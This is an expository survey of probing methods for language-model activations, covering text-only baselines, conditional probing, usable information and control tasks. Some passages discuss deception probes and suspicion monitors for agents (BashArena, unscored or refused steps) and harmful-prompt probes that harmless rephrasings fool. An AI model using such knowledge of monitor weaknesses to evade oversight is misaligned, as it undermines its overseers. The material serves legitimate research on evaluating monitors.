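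The question alone can reveal a lot about whether a model will answer correctly. If a model is more accurate on science than on history, the topic predicts many of its mistakes. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by guessing. Flaws in a dataset can also make the label easier to predict. One question in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, is what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. The only accepted answer is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A classifier can learn that answers to "field of work" questions are usually marked wrong.

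To measure this, Seo and colleagues turned each question into a vector with sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters. They trained a classifier on those vectors to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. Its score is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They then subtracted it from the score of a probe with the same architecture on Llama's own activations:

$$\text{model-side contribution} \approx \text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AQE}$$

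They did this for ParaRel twice, first with the same subject domains in training and testing, then with 15 domains for training and 16 others for testing. The scores below are AUROCs multiplied by 100.

| ParaRel | Probe | Question alone (AQE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same domains | 88.8 | 82.6 | 6.2 |
| Separate domains | 70.3 | 57.6 | 12.8 |

The input-only classifier scored 82.6 even though it received nothing from Llama except the labels. Reported alone, the 88.8 would have seemed to show that Llama represents the extent of its own knowledge. Both scores fell sharply when the training and test data came from separate domains, which means that much of the original success depended on domain-specific cues.

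Seo and colleagues also conclude from the larger difference that the model-side signal plays a bigger part once the question-side shortcuts are weaker. This rests on their assumption that AUROCs add:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{both}} \approx \text{AUROC}_{\text{question}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{model}}$$

Adding AUROCs directly doesn't work, because two useless signals that score 50 each would add up to a perfect 100. Measuring every score as its distance from 50 solves that problem, but the scale is still uneven, because the same extra information raises an AUROC of 83 by less than it raises one of 58.

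A different assumption shows how much this matters. Suppose that each part gives a normally distributed score, equally spread for right and wrong answers, and that the two scores are independent within each group. The AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $d$ is the distance between the group means in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best combination of the two scores has $d^2 = d_{\text{question}}^2 + d_{\text{model}}^2$. Writing $z = \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$ gives

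$$z_{\text{model}} = \sqrt{z_{\text{both}}^2 - z_{\text{question}}^2}$$

With the same domains, this is $\sqrt{1.214^2 - 0.939^2} = 0.77$, or an AUROC of 78 for the model-side part alone. With separate domains, it is $\sqrt{0.534^2 - 0.190^2} = 0.50$, or 69. Subtraction makes the model-side part look twice as large with separate domains, while this calculation makes it look smaller. There is no particular reason to believe the normal model either, but because the two methods disagree, the data don't establish whether the model-side part grew or shrank.

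The sentence encoder may also miss information about the question that Llama's activations contain, in which case the subtraction counts that information as part of the model's internal state rather than the input. The probe may also fail on new domains because its learned weights don't transfer, even if the activations still contain the information.

Seo and colleagues also tested a confidence score based on the model's own outputs. They told the model to answer in one word and used the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. On ParaRel with the same domains, this scored 69.2, far behind the probe. With separate domains, it scored 73.1, slightly ahead of the probe's 70.3.

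### When text keeps up and when it doesn't

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* applied this kind of comparison to two labels on the same 784 questions. The most demanding baseline used the question's length and other numerical features, its subject, and a category for how hard the annotator expected it to be. In predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the probe beat the best baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between folds. On obscure questions alone, the probe was 2.5 points behind.

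The probe did better at predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. It led by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B. The paper argues that the model decides whether to refuse, so its late activations must encode that decision, whereas correctness is a relation between the answer and the world that the model needn't represent. This contrast doesn't always hold, since Llama's correctness probe led by 21 to 25 points on two other question sets. On Qwen, the refusal probe mostly detects that the model is about to begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the next-token probabilities would probably predict refusals nearly as well.

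Probes for harmful inputs had a much smaller lead over input-only classifiers. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones, with accuracies above 98%. On the same splits, Naive Bayes classifiers using n-grams scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Two classifiers this accurate will agree on most examples whatever features they use, so the similar scores suggest, but don't establish, that the probes rely on the same features as the n-gram classifiers.

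Their other experiments are more damaging. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that scored 99.5% on its own dataset detected 29% of the prompts in HarmBench, a separate dataset containing only malicious prompts. Across the models tested, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 30.5%. A misplaced threshold could explain some of this drop. If all the HarmBench scores shift downward, accuracy can fall sharply even though malicious prompts still score higher than harmless ones.

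Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these as malicious, with accuracies between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. A threshold problem can't so easily explain these results. The probes had evidently learned the form of the requests. The models may still represent harm, since the training data did little to make the probes rely on such a representation.

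Sentiment seems to be different. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a probe-based method reached an AUROC of 0.97, while TF-IDF reached 0.83. The paper attributes the gap to phrases like "not bad", whose meaning doesn't follow from the separate words.

The safety-classifier study, *Regime-Conditional Verification*, favors activations more clearly. Its probes beat both text features and the safety classifier's own confidence score, catching 10 to 48 percentage points more of the unsafe items the classifier had missed than the score did. On one dataset, the probe for Llama-Guard-3 caught 70% of the missed items, while the confidence score caught 22%. The score caught fewer because the classifier had usually labeled these items safe with high confidence.

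Even so, the improvement is over an n-gram baseline. GPT-5-Nano produced the labels by applying the deployer's written policy to the same text, so a baseline that gave GPT-5-Nano the policy would score close to 100%. The result shows that the policy's verdict is much easier to recover from the classifier's activations than from n-grams, but not that the information is missing from the text.

A text baseline can also beat a probe. After changing the target, Sion trained a probe on Gemma-4-31B-it to identify, from six candidates, a state two steps along the untaken path. A pair of related graphs counted as correct only if the probe was right on both, which independent guessing would achieve about 2.8% of the time. The probe was right on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a classifier using seven text features and the model's choice of path was right on 19.5%. That choice is an output of the model, so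 this wasn't strictly a text-only baseline.

The model may still represent the untaken path. When a probe predicts a label less accurately than text features do, the first explanation to check is a fault in the probe. In follow-up tests, Sion found that this type of probe could not reliably identify labels printed in the prompt, although simple linear probes could read the model's choice from the activations with at least 97% accuracy.

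### Deception that is visible in the transcript

An easy way to get examples of deception is to tell a model to deceive, but the transcript then contains the instruction, which a text classifier can detect. Deleting the instruction doesn't solve the problem if the model says that Paris is in Spain, because any reader who knows geography can see that the answer is false. A probe trained on such transcripts may be detecting the instruction or the falsehood rather than an intention to deceive.

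Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes claims that can be checked from the transcript alone, such as what the user asked about, from claims that can't, such as what the model intends. Giving a monitor the model's activations as well as the transcript can improve its performance only on the second kind of claim. Denamganaï interprets earlier work as showing that access to a model's internals helped less than researchers hoped when the transcript was already enough to determine the answer.

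Since a model's activations are a function of its input, the transcript in principle determines everything the model computes. In practice, the question is what a capable reader could work out from the transcript without running the model. To test a deception probe, a researcher therefore needs honest and deceptive transcripts that a good text reader can't tell apart. The transcripts can't be identical, because a single model's activations would then be identical too.

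The natural baseline for a deception probe is therefore another language model that reads the transcript. *Telling FIBS* uses such monitors, which score steps of an agent's work for suspicion from 0 to 100. In BashArena, one of its two test environments, the comparison is uneven. To save money, the outside monitors scored only every fourth step and the last one, while the probes scored every step, and the paper evaluated each method on the steps that method had scored. Some steps also went unscored because the monitors refused them or their providers blocked the request. Those steps may well be the most suspicious, so the treatment of missing scores could affect which method looks better. Comparing both methods on the same steps, and reporting the refused or blocked steps separately, would remove most of the doubt.

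## Measuring what the activations add to the input

A better text-only baseline usually narrows a probe's lead. Information theory implies that a perfect baseline would eliminate the lead, even if the network had done a great deal of useful computation. A researcher who claims that the activations "add information" to the input therefore has to specify what kind of predictor they help and what information that predictor already has.

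### The data-processing argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing amounts to estimating mutual information. This is the number of bits by which knowing the activations $H$ reduces uncertainty about the label $C$:

$$I(H;C) = \text{Ent}(C) - \text{Ent}(C \mid H)$$

$\text{Ent}$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. By the data-processing inequality, $I(\phi(X);C) \le I(X;C)$ for any function $\phi$, so the activations $\phi(X)$ carry no more information about the label $C$ than the input $X$ does.

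Pimentel and colleagues add that the activations carry no less information than the input text. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. The text and the activations then have the same mutual information with the property being probed, and measuring it perfectly would teach us only about the language, not the network. By the same reasoning, a network with random weights would give the same figure.

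They also conclude that researchers should train the most powerful probe they can, which contradicts the common advice to keep probes simple. Any probe's average log loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, reveal about a word's part of speech than a fixed vector for the word. The fixed vectors came from fastText and ignore the rest of the sentence. The true difference cannot be negative, because the activations determine the word, but the estimates were negative in six of the eleven languages. They ranged from −0.13 bits in Turkish to 0.27 in Korean. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to finite training data, which left the probes unable to extract everything the activations contained. They had set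 out to measure how much information was there, but their results also depended on how easily a probe could extract it. They end by urging the field to define ease of extraction.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

The data-processing argument assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with intercepted messages. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decrypted one, since an unlimited reader could break the code. But the decrypted message is much more useful to anyone with limited computing power.

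Their alternative restricts the reader to a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers. If $R$ is whatever the predictor receives, the remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can achieve:

$$\text{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} E[-\log_2 f(C \mid R)]$$

Here $f(C \mid R)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the amount by which receiving $R$ lowers this loss:

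$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to C) = \text{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(C) - \text{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid R)$$

The family $\mathcal{V}$ must include predictors that ignore $R$, so that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

A two-bit input shows how computation can create usable information. Suppose the bits are independent coin flips and the label is 1 when they differ. The input determines the label, so their mutual information is one bit. But neither bit on its own makes the label more likely, so the best linear classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 every time, and the usable information is zero. If a network has a unit that switches on when the bits differ, a linear probe on that unit recovers the full bit.

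In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used this idea to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They argued that numbering every sentence with a different integer would preserve all its mutual information with any label, but the integers would be less useful than BERT's activations. In their view, the data-processing inequality shows only that mutual information was the wrong quantity to measure. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reached a compatible conclusion by limiting the amount of data the reader can learn from. Under its measure too, processing can increase information.

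I find the reply convincing, but it makes every result relative to the chosen family.

If linear classifiers gain from the activations, the network has put the label into a form that they can use. A larger family of classifiers might have extracted the label from the text alone. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property.

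### Subtracting scores and conditioning on the baseline

The comparisons with text-only classifiers mostly subtracted one score from another. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing:

$$\text{Perf}(H) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

$\text{Perf}$ is a predictor's performance on new data, and $B$ is the baseline's features. Subtraction penalises the activations for anything they have lost that the baseline still has. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline's features to both predictors:

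$$\text{Perf}([B;H]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

The brackets denote joining the two vectors end to end. The zeros give both predictors the same number of inputs, although one can also train the second predictor on $B$ alone. With log loss as the measure, this conditional gain estimates the usable information that $H$ adds to $B$.

Part-of-speech tagging shows how the two can disagree. Suppose a text has 100 words, of which 80 can be only one part of speech. The other 20, such as "love", are nouns half the time and verbs half the time. A baseline given only the word gets the 80 right and half of the 20, for an accuracy of 90%. Suppose also that the activations record whether each ambiguous word is a noun or a verb, and nothing about the rest. A probe on the activations gets all 20 ambiguous words right and predicts the most common tag for the other 80, which is correct for, say, 30 of them, so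 its accuracy is 50%.

A predictor given both the activations and the baseline's input gets every word right, a conditional gain of 10 percentage points, because the activations contain exactly the information the baseline lacks. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's instead gives −40 points, which makes the probe look like a complete failure.

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether this matters in real networks. They used linear probes, with each network's first layer, which has one vector per word and no context, as the baseline. In ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the apparent decline.

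The difference was larger in RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers. These gains, in bits, follow from the log losses that they report:

| RoBERTa layer | Subtraction | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

When the baseline is subtracted, RoBERTa appears to lose a fifth of its part-of-speech information between layers 4 and 12. Conditional probing estimates the loss at about 3%. Most of the information lost in the later layers is the word's identity, which the baseline already supplies. For sentiment and named entities, the two methods gave similar trends across layers.

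These gains still don't show that RoBERTa performed grammatical analysis. The baseline has only the word itself, so any information from neighbouring words counts as a gain. If attention merely copied the previous word into the current position, a probe could learn that a word after "the" is probably a noun. Distinguishing such copying from grammatical analysis would require a baseline that includes the neighbouring words.

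*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses activations from early in a model's answer to predict whether the answer will be correct. How much the activations add depends heavily on the baseline. Two surface features, the average and the lowest log-probability of the tokens so far, had an AUROC of 0.515, and adding the activations raised it by 0.243. But a classifier using word counts from the prompt and the same 48 answer tokens reached 0.641, and the activations beat that by only 0.118. A fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the text better than the word-count classifier did, and the paper concludes that, across questions, the activations do not beat every predictor that uses the visible text.

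The same paper compressed the activations and surface features together before fitting some of its combined predictors, and those predictors scored the same as activations alone. Compression can discard a few surface features among thousands of activations. The comparison then only subtracts the surface-feature score from the activations-only score, even though the researcher supplied both inputs. It is safer to compress only the activations and to avoid a penalty that limits the predictor's use of the surface features.

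### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A conditional gain of 0.10 means one thing if the most anyone could add is 0.12, and quite another if it is 0.80. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each score between two reference points. For a numerical label and declared surface features $F$, they are

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{E[\text{Var}(C \mid F)]}{\text{Var}(C)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{E[\text{Var}(C \mid X)]}{\text{Var}(C)}$$

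The floor is the best $R^2$ that any predictor could get from the surface features, and the ceiling is the best it could get from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom. By the data-processing inequality, no probe can beat the ceiling on average. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

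Garg's results for scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, show why the raw score can mislead. The label combined measurement noise with real biological variation, and the floor was the score achieved using only how thoroughly the laboratory had sequenced each cell. On one dataset the probe scored 0.81, with a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.97, so $U = 0.21/0.37 = 0.57$. On another it scored 0.57, with a floor of 0.13 and the same ceiling, so $U = 0.44/0.84 = 0.52$. Although the raw scores differ greatly, the probe covered about half of the distance from floor to ceiling on both datasets.

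$U$ is a difference in scores divided by the headroom, so it also falls when the activations discard surface features. Replacing the probe's score with the score from $F$ and $H$ together gives a conditional version of $U$. With perfect predictors, $U$ is never higher than this version.

Headroom can disappear for two reasons. Suppose the label depends on the surface features and on a hidden quantity $q$ that the model has to infer. If $q$ hardly affects the label, the surface features are nearly enough and the floor rises towards the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity and proves that

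$$\text{headroom} \le \frac{E[k(F)^2\,\text{Var}(q \mid F)]}{\text{Var}(C)}$$

where $k(F)$ is the most that the label can change per unit of $q$. The other possibility, weak identification, is that $q$ matters but the input says little about it. The ceiling then falls towards the floor:

$$\text{headroom} \le \frac{m^2\, I(X;q \mid F)}{2\,\text{Var}(C)}$$

Here $m$ is the largest change in the label that $q$ can cause with the surface features fixed, and the information is measured in nats. When either bound is close to zero, even a perfect representation cannot score much above the floor.

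### A falling score without a worse representation

Garg tested this on small transformers that had to combine the results of 32 simulated studies. Each study reported an estimate $x_i$ of an effect and the estimate's sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true effect varied between studies with variance $\tau^2$, which the model was not given. The correct weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, so to weight the studies correctly, the model must infer $\tau^2$ from how widely the estimates scatter.

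The probe's label was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The floor used only the sampling variances, while the ceiling also used the estimates. Because Garg had written the simulation, it was possible to calculate both exactly. The probe was then tested on familiar data and on data where sampling noise was much larger relative to $\tau^2$:

| | Probe $R^2$ | Floor | Ceiling | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
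| Familiar data | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Shifted data | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third and the largest model's prediction error rose twelvefold. The noisier studies contained much less information about $\tau^2$, so there was less for any model to represent. The share recovered did not fall, and the small rise in $U$ is well within the variation between training runs. Without the ceiling, the results would have suggested that the representation had broken down.

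With linear predictors, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the estimated headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The drop in headroom accounted for most of the lost gain, so the main cause was weak identification, which conditional probing alone would not have revealed.

The model's answers got worse in a way that $U$ doesn't capture. On familiar data, its error was within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator given $\tau^2$. On the shifted data, it was about twice as large. Some of that gap was unavoidable because the model wasn't given $\tau^2$, but the model may also have used what it represented less effectively.

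### Four published probes against their floors

Garg also calculated floors for four well-known claims about what language models represent, using short sequences of characters or words from the text or, for the board game Othello, summaries of the moves. The text features contain nearly everything in the input, so a predictor with no limits could in principle reach the ceiling with them. Garg estimated how much a predictor can learn from them using only the probe's training data, so these floors measure usable information.

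The table shows a selection of results. The place-name scores are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. The Othello probes are linear, and Garg retrained them. The ceiling is 1 in every row.

| What the probe predicts | Measure | Floor | Probe | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | $R^2$ | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of US places | $R^2$ | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Coordinates of New York City places | $R^2$ | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
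| Othello board, as black or white | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, as mine or theirs | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's gender | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of a place name. Spelling alone predicts location surprisingly well, partly because some names include a larger region, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The worldwide and US probes still score far above the floor, which is good evidence that Llama-2 contributes geographical knowledge. The New York result doesn't provide such evidence, because the larger model's score is within the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37 and the 7-billion-parameter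 model's score of 0.22 is below it. Many New York names contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may simply make better use of those cues.

The Othello result depends on how one describes the board. In 2022, Li and colleagues reported that the activations of a transformer they trained on sequences of moves represent the board. Placing a disc flips the opponent's discs that it traps, so tracking the board requires more than remembering who played where. Garg's most informative floor uses who played on each square and how long ago, but does not calculate flips. It gets 80% of squares right, while a linear probe for black, white or empty gets 74%.

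Part of that gap comes from comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear floor. With a linear floor, the figures are 76% and 74.5%, and $U$ is only slightly negative. Conditional probing leads to the same conclusion, since adding the activations to the move features changes accuracy by −0.001. When squares are labeled mine, theirs or empty relative to the player about to move, the linear probe gets 99% and the conditional gain is 0.18.

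The activations must therefore contain the effect of the flips, even though a linear probe for black and white can't recover it. Converting "mine" to "black" requires combining it with whose turn it is, the same kind of problem as the two-bit example. A score below the floor can mean that the researcher chose the wrong label or family of predictors, rather than that the information is missing.

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that models represent truth along a direction that works across datasets. Wording alone predicts truth at close to chance on most of their datasets, but with 97% to 99% accuracy on comparisons of numbers, so a probe's success on those comparisons shows little about what the activations add. Transfer to a different kind of statement is stronger evidence. Probes trained on number comparisons scored 0.97 on translations from Spanish, where the wording learned from the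 comparisons predicts truth no better than chance. Probes trained on ordinary and negated statements about cities also reached 0.96 to 0.99 on negated translations. A probe that detected only familiar word pairings would struggle with these, because "not" reverses which pairings are true.

Transfer failed in some cases, though. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified 7% of "smaller than" statements for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 55% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The 93% error rate suggests that the smaller model's probe had learned which number was bigger rather than whether the statement was true.

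For user attributes, the floor is about as accurate as the probes. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 94% to 98%. The floor, which uses only word and character counts, scored 92% to 98%, and every probe's accuracy was within its 95% interval. The conversations were written by language models playing users with a given attribute, so the text was full of clues. When Garg fitted the floor to conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that some of the clues were specific to the model writing the dialogue. These results don't rule out that Llama-2-Chat represents its users, but testing that would require conversations that don't give the attribute away.

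### How far to trust the normalised score

Only Othello has a ceiling of exactly 1, because the moves fully determine the board. For the other three claims, Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to the highest possible value. This can only lower a positive $U$. If the true ceiling for places worldwide were 0.95, the probe would have recovered 88% of the headroom instead of 77%. A floor that is too low raises $U$. If better text features raised the floor to 0.75, the share would fall to 64%. The two errors may partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

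An underestimated ceiling can make a representation look nearly perfect. In the simulated studies, linear predictors gave a ceiling of 0.63 for familiar data, while the exact value was 0.82. When the probe also used linear predictors, $U$ came out at 0.95 rather than 0.78.

When the headroom is small, $U$ is too unstable to be useful. For education, a probe one percentage point below the floor has a $U$ of −0.24, so Garg compares raw accuracies instead.

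Like the conditional gain, $U$ depends on the declared surface features. When no single choice of features is obvious, Garg recommends reporting several increasingly demanding floors. On the black-and-white Othello board, a nonlinear probe recovered 72% of the headroom over a floor based only on the move number and the square's position, and 45% over a floor based on who had played where. Reporting both figures shows how much of the first came from remembering the moves.

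### Predicting the activations from the features

All these methods use activations to predict a label. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction with what they call an encoding probe, a method familiar from neuroscience. They fit a linear regression that predicts the activations from several sets of features at once, then remove one set and fit it again. The measure is the unexplained variance:

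$$UV = 1 - R^2$$

If removing a set of features raises $UV$, those features explain something about the activations that the others don't. This test controls for overlap between features and puts their contributions on a common scale, which ordinary probe scores lack. In the speech model wav2vec2, for instance, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes. The encoding probe showed that speech sounds explained more of the activations than speaker identity did.

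The two directions gave the most different results for a version of wav2vec2 that Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from its top layers at well above the baseline rate, but phonetic features accounted for very little of the variance in those layers' activations. Removing these features from the regression barely changed how much variance it explained, while removing speaker identity left almost all the variance unexplained.

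For the same reason, a small contribution in an encoding probe isn't evidence that a concept is absent or unimportant. If 4,096 activations all vary independently and equally, a concept stored in just one of them accounts for at most about 0.02% of the variance, even if a probe can read it perfectly and the model relies on it. Someone looking for a deception signal would learn more from the conditional gain. An encoding probe is better suited to finding out what a layer mostly represents.

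It also has the problem of choosing features. Shen and colleagues found that syntactic features explained variance in BERT beyond what fixed word vectors could, and they took this as evidence that the model encodes syntax in its own right. But their syntactic features included word position and sentence length. BERT receives each token's position as part of its input, so some of the apparent contribution of syntax may come from position alone. Moving position and length into the comparison set would show how much of that contribution remains.

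## Separating what the model learned from what the probe learned

Some of a conditional gain can come from a rule that the probe learned and the network doesn't use. Researchers check for this by changing one part of the experiment and keeping the rest the same. They can train the probe on labels that the network had no way of learning, or probe a network that has learned nothing. A newer method, latent causal probing, changes the rules that connect the text to the labels.

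### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the random-label check, which they call a control task, for part-of-speech tagging. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from a set of 45, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in the real data. If "ran" was tagged as a determiner, it was a determiner in every sentence. Because the tags are arbitrary, ELMo, the model they probed, could not have learned them from its training text. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word from its activations and memorising that word's tag. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the probe's training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

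They call the gap between the two scores selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

These are their results, in percent, for the first contextual layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

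The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task, but it can memorise almost any tagging of the vocabulary. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, slightly lowered the large probe's selectivity. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity a great deal and barely reduced accuracy.

The large probe also often mistagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it combined separate signs of a plural and a proper noun, which the linear probe was less able to do. If so, the probe learned this rule itself rather than extracting it from ELMo.

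A control task can stop a false claim before publication. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried to read the answers to simple tasks from the activations of six models. When the task was to name an object's colour, the correct answer was among a nonlinear probe's top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in every model, but probes trained on the control labels did as well or better. Ten guesses probably cover most of the common colours whatever the object is, so the score was uninformative. This result doesn't show that the activations lack colour information, because the score could be high without it, leaving little room for improvement. When the task was to name the broader category a word belongs to, the real score was at least 93% on two versions of Gemma, while the control score was at most 20%.

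Many papers use a weaker check, shuffling the labels across examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a probe that sorts the evidence available to a model into three classes. Accuracy fell from between 69% and 91% to an average of 33.2%, almost exactly chance. But no probe can predict shuffled labels on new examples better than chance, because the labels have no relation to the examples. The check can catch a leak between the training and test data, but a probe that only counted words would pass it too. For this reason, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a comparison with lexical features.

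### Whether only the probe can learn random labels

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as learnable only by the probe itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a problem with this. Instead of attaching a classifier, they trained a prefix of 200 vectors that, placed before the text, gets GPT-2 to output the part of speech itself. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The scores are accuracies in percent:

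| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The prefix is the worst of the three methods when judged by selectivity, but the best when judged by the untrained copy. This is because the prefix barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.6%, when the model is untrained.

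The random-tag columns explain the contradiction. All three scores fell when the model's weights were random, so learning random tags does not depend on the probe alone. A method has to identify each word before it can look up that word's tag, and GPT-2's training made words easier to identify. Control accuracy therefore measures both how much the probe can memorise and how easily it can recover the word.

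Differences in selectivity between layers are hard to interpret. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second contextual layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the word's identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on other information. But selectivity could also rise if a layer lost the word's identity without gaining any grammatical information. Conditional probing avoids this ambiguity by giving the word to both of the predictors it compares.

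Selectivity can be negative even when the probe has found something real. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) probed two models during training for grammatical properties such as a word's distance from the word it depends on. The random labels, fixed for each word, were always easier to decode than the real ones, which depend on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity was therefore negative, but it rose steadily as the models trained. On tasks about short word sequences, selectivity was higher than the probe's own score. The test set contained only new sequences, so the control probe did worse than guessing the mean, and subtracting its negative $R^2$ raised selectivity.

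The objection does not affect comparisons between ordinary probes on the same activations. Both probes in the first table had access to the same information about each word, and one memorised far more. Selectivity is useful for choosing between such probes, but we can learn little about the model from a single value.

### Controls for position in a chain of reasoning

A probe can memorise positions as well as words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted control tasks to position. They had a model reason step by step and saved its activations at each token. They then ran the same question with an instruction to give only the answer, and replaced the activations at the last position of that prompt with one of the saved vectors. They labelled the saved vector "recovering" if the model now answered correctly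 and "failed" otherwise. A linear probe trained to predict this label from the vector alone had an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B.

Earlier positions in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by estimating how far into the chain a vector comes from. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to measure this:

| Labels | What a probe has to learn | AUROC |
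|---|---|---|
| Real | Whether the vector recovers the answer | 0.836 |
| One random label per position | An arbitrary label for each position | 0.615 |
| Real labels shuffled among vectors at the same position | The success rate at each position | 0.552 |

The random labels are the direct equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's. The shuffled labels test the rival explanation more closely, because every position keeps its real success rate. Position alone gets a probe only 0.05 above chance, so it explains little of the 0.836. The real probe also beat the shuffled control in all 50 combinations of task and model. On one task for Qwen 2.5 7B, however, it led by only 0.04 and was barely above chance.

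But the shuffle mixes labels from different questions at a given position, so if some questions are easier than others, it also breaks the link between a question's difficulty and its labels. A probe that recognised easy questions from their wording would then beat the control without detecting anything about the state of the reasoning. Scoring the probe only on pairs of vectors from the same question, at nearby positions, would remove most of this advantage.

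### Running the probe on an untrained network

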